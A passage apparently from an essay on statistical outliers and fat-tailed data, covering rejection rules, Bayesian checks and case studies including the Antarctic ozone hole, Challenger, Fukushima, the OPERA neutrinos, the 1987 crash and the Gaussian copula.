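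The insurance is nearly worthless for someone who has only three readings and must estimate the spread from them. To keep the premium at 2 per cent, the rule could reject the highest reading only if it was more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the lowest was. Anscombe calls this "utterly useless and absurd".

### The case against

An analyst can call a reading improbable only by assuming a model, and the outlier may be evidence against that model. According to *Detection of outliers in measurements* (Bruno and Svoronos, 2012), the two methods chemists use most, Chauvenet's criterion and versions of the Q-test, both assume a normal distribution. NIST's software manual warns that when data aren't normally distributed, Grubbs' test may be detecting the non-normality rather than an outlier. These rules fail worst on fat-tailed data, where extreme values are an ordinary part of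 what the analyst is measuring.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar compare the problem to measuring the depth of the sea with a weighted line. A ship that takes soundings at intervals can chart the bottom well if the depth changes gradually, but it can still hit an isolated pinnacle of rock. More soundings of the same kind are a poor way to check for pinnacles. The crew would have to drag a line along the bottom instead.

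Robust methods don't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what the bulk of the data represents and how quickly to discount the rest. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) argued that statisticians were putting too much effort into robust estimators and should instead build models that describe reality better. This is good advice when there are enough outliers to suggest a better model. But with a single strange reading, an analyst can't tell from the data alone whether the model or the measurement is wrong.

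### Error or discovery

Outside evidence can settle whether an outlier is an error or a real effect, and the Bayesian reasoning behind Laplace's rule shows how much is needed. Suppose that, before any further check, an error is 100 times as likely as a real new effect. Someone who discards every outlier will be right about 99 times in 100, but will also discard every real discovery.

Now suppose a second, independent instrument gives the same strange value. If the effect is real, the second reading should agree almost every time. If the first reading was an error, the second would agree only by chance, say once in 1,000. The odds of error to effect change from 100 to 1 to

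100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10

so a real effect is now ten times as likely as an error. One good check has reversed a very strong presumption. None of the rejection rules in the table allows for this. Anscombe deliberately restricted his own study to "impartial" rules that ignore prior knowledge, and he noted the odd result when only two readings exist and they disagree badly. An impartial rule must reject both or toss a coin, whereas an experienced observer will usually know which one to doubt.

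The calculation depends heavily on the two instruments' errors being independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that whatever spoiled the first reading would spoil the second in the same way, perhaps because one technician calibrated both instruments. If the first reading is wrong, the probability that the second agrees with it is then about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the odds are still about 10 to 1 in favour of error. With only a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault, the odds are roughly even. Repeating a measurement on the same instrument may therefore add almost no evidence.

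A faulty second reading can also lead people to reject a real effect. Suppose the second instrument gives an ordinary value, and people believe it misses a real effect only once in 100 times. They would then consider that value 100 times as likely if the first reading was an error, so the odds against the effect would rise from 100 to 1 to about 10,000 to 1. If the instrument in fact misses real effects half the time, the odds should rise only to about 200 to 1. A faulty reading misled NASA in this way in 1984, when a ground station contradicted its low ozone readings over Antarctica because the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, according to a letter published in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). Analysts should check an ordinary second reading as carefully as the unusual first one.

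### Flag, keep and explain

The analyst should flag an outlier and keep it on file, since a later check can change the decision about it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise writing any known cause next to the value, even when it is only a typing mistake, because such mistakes tend to recur. Finding the cause can also reveal errors that no rule would catch. In one of their invented examples, a wrongly set instrument spoils four of 20 readings, but only one of the four looks unusual, so an analyst who deletes that one without looking for the cause leaves the other three in the data.

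How to treat an outlier depends on its cause. NIST recommends correcting a known error if possible and deleting it if not. Iglewicz and Hoaglin would keep an unexplained outlier in the analysis even if it looks wrong, preferably using a robust method that limits its effect. For borderline cases, they suggest running the analysis with and without the outlier. PCI Magazine's *Do Outliers Really Lie?* reports similar advice from the statistician William Kruskal, who held that researchers should always report an outlier and exclude it from the analysis only for a sound, stated reason. For the ten pressures, that means publishing both 98.6 and 100.9 and, if possible, explaining how the two low readings arose.

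The analyst should also choose the rule before looking at the data. Pearson and Chandra Sekar warn that almost any sample has some feature that looks exceptional if someone searches for one. With the ten pressures, an experimenter could pick Peirce's criterion to get a precise result or Chauvenet's to keep the low readings, and could cite a respectable authority for either choice.

### Cleaning training data

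People who prepare training data often have millions of records and can't investigate each outlier, so they rely on automatic filters. These filters rest on the same assumptions as other rejection rules. A limit of three standard deviations removes about 2,700 good readings per million from normally distributed data, which rarely matters. But when the data are rainfall measurements or insurance claims, it removes the worst storms and the largest losses along with the typing errors. Anscombe defended routine rejection only for estimating averages from roughly normal data, so his defence doesn't cover models meant to forecast extremes.

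Automation also makes the mistake harder to notice. If the same filter cleans both the training data and the test data, the test leaves out the cases that the model never learned. Measured accuracy may even improve, because the hardest cases are gone. Sun and colleagues could measure the damage from removing strong cyclones from the training data because they kept such storms in the test data. A team that accidentally removed the storms from both sets would not detect the damage.

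The remedy is much the same as for ten pressures. The team can keep the original values, flag the suspicious ones, test the model with and without the flagged records, and investigate a sample of them by hand. It can also count the flags by place and date. Typing errors should be scattered fairly evenly, so a cluster of flags suggests either a faulty instrument or a real event.

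## Observations set aside that proved important

In 1984, flagged readings clustered in NASA's satellite measurements of ozone over Antarctica. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The flagged readings came from a seasonal loss of ozone so large that people now call it the ozone hole. This is probably the best-known case of scientists setting aside readings that proved important, but the usual account is partly wrong.

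### The ozone hole

In the popular version, NASA's software threw away the low ozone readings as errors, so three British scientists with a ground instrument found the ozone hole first. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* gives a similar account. It claims that the software flagged the readings and set them aside, and that scientists overlooked them until the British announcement, which it misdates to October 1985. The Week's *Joseph Farman, 1930–2013*, an obituary of the British team's leader, repeats a newspaper's description of the episode as "one of the greatest scientific oversights of all time".

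Scientists expected ozone to fall only slightly. The normal spring value in Antarctica was about 300 Dobson units (DU), each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. In the 1970s, chemists had warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's ozone measurements, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that models predicted a global loss of about 1 per cent a decade. But *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, put the loss over the British station at Halley Bay at about 30 per cent, though only in spring.

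NASA received a report of low ozone measurements from the ground before anyone there saw the low values in the satellite data. On 10 October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre that Halley Bay was recording about 200 Dobson units, and asked whether satellites confirmed this. The centre worked with balloons and rockets, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there passed the question to the satellite team in Maryland. That team couldn't have answered then anyway, because its processing was running about nine months late and nobody looked at the October 1983 measurements until mid-1984.

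In a 1990 letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Richard McPeters described how software screened the satellite's ozone readings. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, so even an error rate of one in 1,000 would have produced 50,000 bad readings, too many to check by hand. The software therefore flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as a possible error, because nobody had ever reliably measured so little ozone. It did not delete the flagged readings, and the staff noticed a sudden increase in flags.

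The NASA team suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled out a malfunction. They then checked data from the South Pole ground station, which had wrongly reported about 300 Dobson units of ozone where the satellite showed less than 180. The Halley Bay readings would have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the international archive that NASA used. In October 1984, the South Pole station sent its new measurements directly to the NASA team, and these agreed with the satellite data. The team submitted a summary of its findings in December for a conference in Prague the following August.

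The British team published first, in May 1985, 19 months after Shanklin's letter. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the decline and pointed out that people had accepted models for a latitude of 30° north as estimates for the whole world. In August, Pawan Bhartia showed the Prague conference a satellite map on which the loss covered all of Antarctica, and the *New York Times* printed one in November.

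### Flagged or thrown away?

In his letter, McPeters calls it a myth that the computer code threw the data out. But in a later paper, Bhartia and McPeters say that the processing caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. Both statements can be true, because the software did more than compare each reading with a limit.

The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and an algorithm inferred the ozone total from it using 21 standard profiles (typical patterns of how ozone varies with height). The profiles, built from earlier measurements, covered ozone totals from 200 to 650 DU. The algorithm couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so although the original measurements survived, the most important ones had no trustworthy ozone value.

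The team temporarily extrapolated the profiles linearly to lower ozone totals. For example, they could estimate a 150 DU profile by taking the 200 DU profile and subtracting the difference between the 250 and 200 DU profiles at each height. Balloon measurements later showed that the extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but correcting them changed the maps only slightly.

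Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. If so, the 180 DU limit caused almost no delay. The backlog took about eight months, and finding a ground station whose readings agreed took about four more. Both men were defending their own team, and accounts of when processing began vary from June to August 1984. But the summary for Prague was written before the British paper came out, which disproves the claim that NASA looked at its data only after being embarrassed. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular version himself, concludes that poor communication between separate groups mattered more than overconfidence in algorithms.

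The software was still partly at fault. A reader's comment under Schmidt's article quotes Farman as recalling that about 70 per cent of the October data were flagged and that nobody had set up the system to report the total. A lower limit also can't detect a gradual decline until values cross it, so ozone could fall from 300 DU to 200 without raising a flag. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in an interview in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that there were hints of the hole as early as 1981. Shanklin found the decline by plotting each year's lowest spring values at Halley Bay, from a record that began in the 1950s. The plot showed a trend even though most of those readings would have passed any test for outliers.

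### A false ozone hole

Keeping every low reading would have caused a different mistake. In 1958, the French station Dumont d'Urville reported spring ozone values of 110 to 120 DU, about as low as those now seen in the ozone hole. Some people later took these readings as evidence that the hole existed before CFCs could have caused it. But NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, notes that more extensive measurements from other Antarctic stations that year did not show the loss, and concludes that the French method, which used photographic plates, was unreliable. Scientists needed measurements from other stations to tell that the 1958 readings were wrong and the 1983 readings were right, because they could not tell from the values alone.

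The British team also rejected readings, and Farman made his discovery while using much the same caution for which people later criticised NASA. In Norton (1999), *Interview of Joseph Farman*, he explains that spring ozone normally rose and fell with the temperature high above the station, so he distrusted a jump in ozone without a matching jump in temperature. His staff searched the original notebooks for copying errors and left out readings they still doubted. In 1977 he had also dismissed slight downward trends in his own data because his two stations disagreed. He remembered other scientists reporting ozone trends in India and Australia that turned out to come from faulty instruments or calculations.

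### Challenger

NASA's software set aside abnormal readings, but leaving out normal ones can do just as much harm. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, when the temperature would be about 31°F (−1°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned that cold could make the rings fail, but managers at the company and at NASA rejected a delay. After liftoff, a joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died.

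On a call the night before Challenger's launch, engineers and managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. The seven damaged flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* plotted those flights in one graph and included the undamaged flights in a second. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

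There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24, and in 35 of them all four come from the seven damaged flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage, as they did, would therefore be 35/10,626, or about one in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the data, but the seven damaged flights alone show no sign of a link with temperature.

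Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, estimated what the full record could have shown before the launch. They used the 23 flights with data on the condition of the rings. Each flight had six main rings in the joints that concerned them, and they fitted a curve for the chance p that any one of these would suffer damage at a temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit:

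ln(p/(1−p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

The curve puts the chance of damage to each ring at about 14 per cent at 60°F and about 82 per cent at 31°F, which means damage to roughly five of the six rings at the lower temperature. Damage did not usually destroy a shuttle, because each joint had a backup ring. Dalal and his colleagues allowed for the further steps that would lead to disaster and estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at about 2 per cent at 60°F and at least 13 per cent at 31°F.

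No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F depends on extending the curve 22 degrees beyond the data. The three statisticians also knew which part had failed and which variable to study. The engineers lacked that advantage but still initially advised against launching below 53°F. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision never heard this advice, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. A better graph might have helped the engineers win the argument that night, but senior officials would still not have known about the dispute.

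### Fukushima and the tsunami of 869

The evidence neglected at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was more than 1,100 years old. A court chronicle describes an earthquake in 869 and a flood that drowned about 1,000 people near modern Sendai, roughly 100 kilometres north of the plant. From around 1990, geologists found sand that this tsunami had carried kilometres inland. Older layers of sand below it suggested such floods came every 800 to 1,100 years.

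The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves from Chile that reached a nearby port in 1960. By 2009, the company had raised its estimate to 6.1 metres. At an official hearing that year, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's safety review left out the earthquake of 869. A company representative replied that the earthquake had not done much damage.

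In 2008, TEPCO estimated how high a tsunami could reach at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Japanese government's investigation committee, which reported in 2011 and 2012, found that the company's engineers had used a model of the 869 earthquake and got waves of about 9 metres. Waves that high would have flooded the seawater pumps, which stood 4 metres above sea level, but not the reactor buildings, where the ground was at 10 metres. Another calculation that year assumed that an earthquake like one in 1896 could strike off Fukushima, as government seismologists had warned in 2002, and gave a height of 15.7 metres. Managers treated this result as hypothetical, asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question and built no new defences. TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 13 metres high flooded the plant, cut off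 its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

The inquiry set up by Japan's parliament (2012) called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. It also criticised the civil engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights because power companies had improperly influenced that method.

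TEPCO had reasons for doubt. The known damage from the 869 tsunami was well to the north, and nobody was sure where or how strongly the fault had slipped. The model of that earthquake alone did not predict water around the reactor buildings. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, partly because a seawall designed around the 15.7-metre calculation would probably not have stopped the larger 2011 tsunami. But TEPCO could have waterproofed important rooms or put backup generators on higher ground, and neither measure required a precise forecast. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely. Another company had built it 14.8 metres above sea level, partly because one of its senior engineers took the 869 tsunami seriously.

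The method that set the design height relied on better-documented earthquakes, so it left out the tsunami of 869 without anyone deleting it from a dataset. Such an old event is hard to measure, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it provides no information.

### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported a result that seemed to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. They had timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel that far. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would, which would mean they travelled about 25 parts in a million faster.

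The neutrinos' measured speed was six standard deviations from the speed of light, far too many to blame on chance. But the standard deviation covered only the errors that the physicists had allowed for. In November, to rule out a mistake about when the particles had set off, they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same answer. The repeat could not detect a fault in the timing equipment at Gran Sasso because it used the same equipment.

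Early in 2012, the OPERA team found a poorly connected fibre-optic cable between a GPS receiver and the experiment's main clock. It delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early. A clock running at slightly the wrong speed had partly offset the error. ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, measured neutrinos from the same source travelling at the speed of light, within measurement uncertainty, and OPERA's corrected result agreed.

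Most physicists had doubted the OPERA result from the start, and they had good evidence. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had been 25 parts in a million faster than light, they would have arrived about four years before it. Those neutrinos had much less energy than the ones from CERN, so the 1987 observation did not completely rule out the OPERA result, but it made an equipment fault far more likely. The OPERA physicists published an outlier they could not explain and asked others to check it, which seems to be the lesson of the ozone story, but people who simply dismissed this outlier would have been right.

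### What a list of cases can prove

Writers remember the ozone hole, Challenger and Fukushima because the neglected evidence turned out to matter. They rarely write about a scientist who discards a strange reading that really was a copying error. A list of famous cases therefore can't show how often dismissing an outlier is a mistake.

We can't work out how often dismissing an outlier is a serious mistake from the famous cases alone, because we also need to know how many outliers were dismissed in total. Ten famous mistakes would be one in 100 if scientists dismissed 1,000 outliers over the same period, but one in a million if they dismissed ten million. The true number of mistakes could also be far higher than ten, because it includes important outliers that people dismissed and never found out about.

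The list is still unrepresentative with the neutrinos included. We know about OPERA's loose cable because the team announced its result before finding the fault. Most laboratories that find a loose cable fix it without reporting it. We can therefore learn very little about outliers in general by comparing the number of famous discoveries with the number of famous false alarms.

Retelling also simplifies these cases, which makes them seem to better support a general rule about outliers. The ozone story spread as a warning about computers that throw data away, and Bhartia and McPeters complain that this version reached textbooks and scholarly articles. Blaming the Challenger crew's deaths on one missing graph leaves out the years, described by the Rogers Commission, in which NASA and Thiokol came to treat the joint problem as an acceptable risk.

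Even so, one well-documented case is enough to show that careful people can set aside their most important evidence and, if it is detailed, how they did it. This supports part of the third premise, that some dismissed observations prove to matter more than the rest. It doesn't show what share of them do, or whether a particular laboratory should change its rules.

To estimate that share, someone would have to record every dismissed outlier and thoroughly investigate a random sample. Suppose a team checks 200 and finds that all were errors. By the rule of three, up to 1.5 per cent of the rest could still be real. For a laboratory that dismisses 50,000 outliers a year, that is up to 750 real readings. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks with no real readings among them. Such a study could show that a laboratory is careless, but it would rarely be large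 enough to rule out an occasional disastrous mistake.

Whether such rare mistakes justify more checking depends on what they cost. If a thorough check costs $1,000 and missing an important outlier costs $1 billion, checking every outlier pays if more than one in a million is important. If a miss costs only $1 million, checking them all pays only if more than one in 1,000 is important.

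## Why one observation can outweigh all the others

How much a missed observation matters depends on how large it can be compared with the rest. For thin-tailed quantities such as height, no single value matters much, but in the stock market, which is fat-tailed, one day's loss can exceed years of ordinary losses.

### Two heights and two fortunes

Taleb imagines two random people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres. The most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. If two random people instead have $36 million between them, the most likely combination is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

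Under the normal curve, large values become rare so quickly that two moderately large values are more likely than one very large one. The chance of two values in a row more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1.8 in a million. A single value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 1,800 times less likely.

By contrast, when two people's combined wealth is very large, one of them probably has most of it. In Taleb's illustration, one person in 4,000 has more than $8 million and one in 16,000 has more than $16 million. If the pattern continues, one in 64,000 has more than $32 million. The chance that two random people both have more than $16 million is 1 in 256 million, which is 4,000 times smaller than the chance that one particular person has more than $32 million.

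Insurers depend on bad years coming from many moderate claims, because they can't spread the risk of one enormous claim over many customers. Taleb concludes that where a catastrophe is possible, nobody should sell insurance without a maximum payout.

### Power laws

In Taleb's wealth figures, doubling the fortune always divides the number of people by four. This is a *power law*. For large values of x, the chance that a quantity X exceeds x is

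P(X > x) = C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, so α is 2 in the wealth example. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail.

The exponent also determines whether the quantity has a mean. Suppose we sort people into bands of wealth, each starting at twice the level of the one before. Each band has 2^α times fewer people than the last, but they are twice as rich on average. If α is greater than 1, each band adds less to the total than the one before, and the sum is finite. If α is 1 or less, the contributions never shrink and the mean is infinite. For the simplest power law, the *Pareto distribution* with a smallest value of 1, the mean is

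∫ x × αx^(−α−1) dx = α/(α−1)

with the integral running from 1 to infinity, provided that α is greater than 1. The variance depends on squares, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2. The *fourth moment*, the average of the fourth powers, requires α to be greater than 4. Any actual sample has a finite mean and variance, so a spreadsheet will always produce an answer. If the true value is infinite, that answer keeps jumping as new extremes arrive.

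As a threshold moves from 5 to 20 standard deviations from the centre, the probability of exceeding it falls by a factor of about 10^82 under a normal curve, but by a factor of only (20/5)³, or 64, under a power law with α = 3.

Fat tails make only some large deviations more common, so a fat-tailed quantity can appear less variable than a normal one most of the time. Taleb notes that between 75 and 95 per cent of its values can lie within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68 per cent under the normal curve. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, likewise found that the overwhelming majority of daily changes in American share prices from 1950 to 2012 lay within one standard deviation.

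### The crash of 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 20.46 per cent, according to McKeon and Netter's *What Caused the 1987 Stock Market Crash and Lessons for the 2008 Crash*. ThinkAdvisor's *Black Monday* (2012) gives the second-largest one-day fall as 12.3 per cent, in 1929. *Lessons From The October 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an analysis on the trading blog Price Action Lab, reports that daily changes before the crash had a standard deviation of 0.809 per cent and that the largest fall since 1960 had been 6.7 per cent. The crash was therefore about 25 standard deviations from the mean.

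Under a normal curve, the chance of such a fall on a given day is about 3 in 10^138. A Society of Actuaries newsletter (1998) pointed out that this is the wrong figure to use, because the crash was one of more than 25,000 recorded daily returns. The chance of at least one such fall in the whole record is still only about 8 in 10^134.

A power law gives a much more believable answer. The 1987 fall was about three times as large as the 6.7 per cent fall in 1962, so with α = 3 it should be about 28 times as rare. If falls of at least 6.7 per cent happen once in 28 years, as the record from 1960 suggests, falls like that of 1987 should happen about once in 800 years. A century of data would have roughly a one in eight chance of containing one. The estimate is crude because it relies on a single earlier fall and an assumed exponent. With α = 2, such falls would happen about once in 260 years,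 and with α = 4, about once in 2,400.

The standard deviation of market returns changes over time, and it may have risen before the crash. The market had already fallen by 10.12 per cent in the previous three trading days, the largest three-day decline in more than 40 years, according to McKeon and Netter. If the standard deviation had quadrupled to about 3.2 per cent by that Monday, the crash would have been 6.3 standard deviations from the mean, with a probability of about one in 8 billion under a normal curve. That is far less absurd than the probability without the increase, but still hard to believe. Normal curves with different standard deviations also produce fat tails when combined, so a model that lets the standard deviation change already departs from a single normal curve.

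One extreme value can be strong evidence against the normal curve. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, two of its partners called the losses a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb puts the chance of such an event at about 1 in 10^23 under a normal curve and 1 in 203 under a particular power law with α = 2. By Bayes' rule, someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure of the normal curve should then give it a probability of about 2 in 10^18. However, the calculation allows only those two explanations, and the partners might have estimated the standard deviation badly. A record without extreme values can't be equally strong evidence for thin tails, because fat-tailed quantities can also go long periods without producing one.

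### Why averages settle slowly

Statisticians expect an average to approach the true mean as they collect more data. For thin-tailed data, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/α). Halving it takes eight times as much data when α = 1.5 and about 280 times as much when α = 1.14. Taleb associates the last value with the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land.

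In his 2020 monograph, Taleb calculates how many observations are needed for an average as accurate as the average of 30 observations from a normal curve. For symmetric distributions, the number is 567 when α = 1.5, about 575,000 when α = 1.25 and about 6 trillion when α = 1.125.

For α = 3, a common estimate for financial prices, *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) estimates that matching 30 normal observations takes 120 from a symmetric fat-tailed distribution and 543 from a Pareto distribution. These figures seem too high. The variance is finite when α = 3, so the error eventually shrinks at the usual rate. If single observations from each distribution have the same average deviation from the mean, as Taleb's definition requires, fewer than 50 observations should be enough for the symmetric distribution and fewer than 75 for the Pareto. The problem is therefore severe when α is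 close to 1 but much milder when it is 3.

### Averages that are usually too low

When the rare values are large and positive, the average of a sample is usually below the true mean. Suppose a quantity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 10,000 and is otherwise 1. Its true mean is about 11. About 90 per cent of samples of 100 contain no large value, so their average is exactly 1. The rest have averages of about 101 or more. The errors cancel out across all possible samples, but a person with only one sample will probably get an average that is far too low.

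Pareto distributions have the same problem. For a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the share of values below the mean is 1 − ((α−1)/α)^α, which is about 92 per cent when α = 1.125. Taleb gives 92 per cent for the 80/20 rule in one passage and 98 per cent for a Pareto distribution in another, but the second figure requires an exponent much closer to 1. He recommends estimating α and calculating the mean from it, which relies on a fitted curve beyond the largest observation.

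If the rare values are losses, a sample that misses them makes the average look too good. Looking only at survivors makes this worse. Suppose a group of investment funds each earn 10 per cent a year, but each has a 5 per cent chance every year of losing everything. After ten years, about 60 per cent of them survive. Every survivor has earned 10 per cent every year, so the standard deviation of its returns is zero. Studying more survivors wouldn't correct either figure, although the true expected return is 4.5 per cent a year and the true standard deviation is about 24 per cent.

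### One day in decades of prices

In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008, revised 2009), Taleb measured how much a single day could contribute to a market's statistics. He collected daily prices for stock indices, currencies, interest rates, metals and other commodities, with records of 16 to 56 years. His table lists 43 variables, though the draft gives the number as 38 in one place. For each variable, he raised every daily change to the fourth power, added up the results and calculated the largest day's share of the total.

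When daily changes are raised to the fourth power, a change 25 times as large as another counts about 390,000 times as much. Fifty-six years contain only about 14,000 trading days, so one crash can outweigh decades of ordinary trading.

| Market | Years of data | Largest day's share of the fourth moment |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 0.94 |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 0.79 |
| Crude oil | 26 | 0.79 |
| Japanese shares (Nikkei) | 23 | 0.72 |
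| Gold | 35 | 0.04 |
| Wheat | 49 | 0.02 |

The most extreme cases aren't typical. One day supplied more than half the total in seven of the 43 markets and less than a tenth in 19, and the median share was 0.12. But even wheat's share was well above what a normal curve would produce, which Taleb expects to be about 0.006 for 10,000 observations, though his later book gives 0.008.

The fourth moment matters because it determines how reliably we can estimate the variance. Statisticians often divide it by the square of the variance to get the *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a normal curve. The S&P 500's kurtosis was 38, but it drops to about 8 or 9 without the day of the 1987 crash. An analyst who had studied the market only up to the previous Friday would have thought its tails were much thinner.

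Taleb says he found no evidence that price changes become normally distributed over longer periods. The evidence in his table is more mixed, since the S&P 500's kurtosis falls from 38 for daily changes to 7.7 for ten-day changes and 5.1 for 66-day changes. He replies that kurtosis tends to fall in small samples and then jump after a large observation. This is plausible, because 56 years contain only about 210 separate 66-day periods, but it also means the longer-period figures can't settle the question.

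He also tested whether large deviations predict later ones. For each market and year, he added up the deviations of more than 7 per cent and compared the total with the next year's. He saw no relationship, although the average size of ordinary changes in one period did predict the average in the next. His result for large deviations doesn't rule out warnings over shorter periods, such as the falls in the three days before the 1987 crash. Large deviations are so rare that a weak relationship between years would be hard to see in a graph.

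### Value-at-risk

Many banks measured their exposure to losses with *value-at-risk*, or VaR. A bank chooses a period and a probability, such as one day and 1 per cent, and calculates how much its current investments would have gained or lost on each of the past 1,000 trading days. Its VaR is the loss that only the ten worst days exceeded. Some banks instead fit a normal curve, which puts this loss 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

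If the VaR is $1 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one day in 100. But the worst loss could be $2 million or $100 million without changing the VaR. A bank could even have a VaR of zero while selling insurance against a disaster, if the disaster had less than a 1 per cent chance of happening in the chosen period.

*Expected shortfall* addresses part of this problem by averaging the losses beyond the limit. Under a normal curve, that average is only about 1.15 times the 1 per cent VaR. Under a power law, it is α/(α−1) times the VaR, which is 1.5 times for α = 3 and three times for α = 1.5. Taleb found a similar pattern in the prices he studied. Losses of more than ten times the average daily change averaged 14.7 times that change, and those of more than 20 times averaged 38.8 times, though there were only 11 of them. Because the average loss keeps rising with the threshold,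 there is no typical crisis that a bank can prepare for.

During the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks that had calculated VaR from calmer years suffered losses far beyond their limits. In August 2007, the finance chief of the investment bank Goldman Sachs told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Even one such move is virtually impossible under a normal curve, so his statement was evidence that the model was wrong. By Taleb's account, the investment bank Morgan Stanley foresaw trouble in the credit market but still needed rescuing because it underestimated the size of the losses.

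### The Gaussian copula

Mortgage investments raised a different problem, because their safety depended on how many borrowers would default together. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) explains how banks pooled mortgages and sold the rights to the repayments in layers called *tranches*. The lowest tranche, typically 5 per cent of the pool, took the first losses. The next 15 per cent took any further losses, and the senior tranche lost money only if more than 20 per cent of the pool defaulted. Rating agencies could therefore give the senior tranche their highest grade, AAA, even if the pool as a whole deserved only BBB.

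If 1,000 borrowers each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting independently, about 50 should default, and 200 defaults would be almost impossible. But a fall in house prices or a recession can hurt them all at once. The *Gaussian copula*, which David Li introduced to credit markets, represents this shared risk with normal curves. A common version works as follows:

1. Give each borrower a score of √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × E. M represents the economy and is the same for everyone, while E represents the borrower's own luck. Both come from a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.
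2. Choose a cutoff that matches the chance of default. For a 5 per cent chance, a borrower defaults if the score is below −1.645.
3. Draw random values of M and E many times, and count the defaults each time.
4. Assign the losses to the tranches from the bottom up, then calculate how often each tranche loses money and how much.

The result depends heavily on both ρ and the default rate. For a very large pool with a 5 per cent default rate, the chance that more than 20 per cent of the loans default is about 1 in 8,800 if ρ is 0.05 and 1 in 23 if ρ is 0.3. If the default rate is 10 per cent instead of 5, the chance is 1 in 51 even when ρ is 0.05, and about 1 in 7 when ρ is 0.3.

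Another weakness of the model is that, for any correlation below 1, events become closer to independent as they become more extreme. If one borrower's score falls below a very low threshold, the chance that another's does too shrinks towards zero as the threshold is lowered. But real borrowers may be most closely linked in extreme conditions, when falling house prices and job losses affect everyone.

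Both inputs became unreliable before the crisis. Banks that sold all their loans had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, so lending standards fell and past default rates became a poor guide to future ones. Modellers also adjusted their formulas to match market prices, so if investors were underestimating the risk, the models underestimated it too. Defaults by subprime borrowers, who have poor credit, rose noticeably in early 2007. Large banks held huge amounts of the supposedly safe senior tranches, so the losses spread through the financial system.

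### Was statistics to blame?

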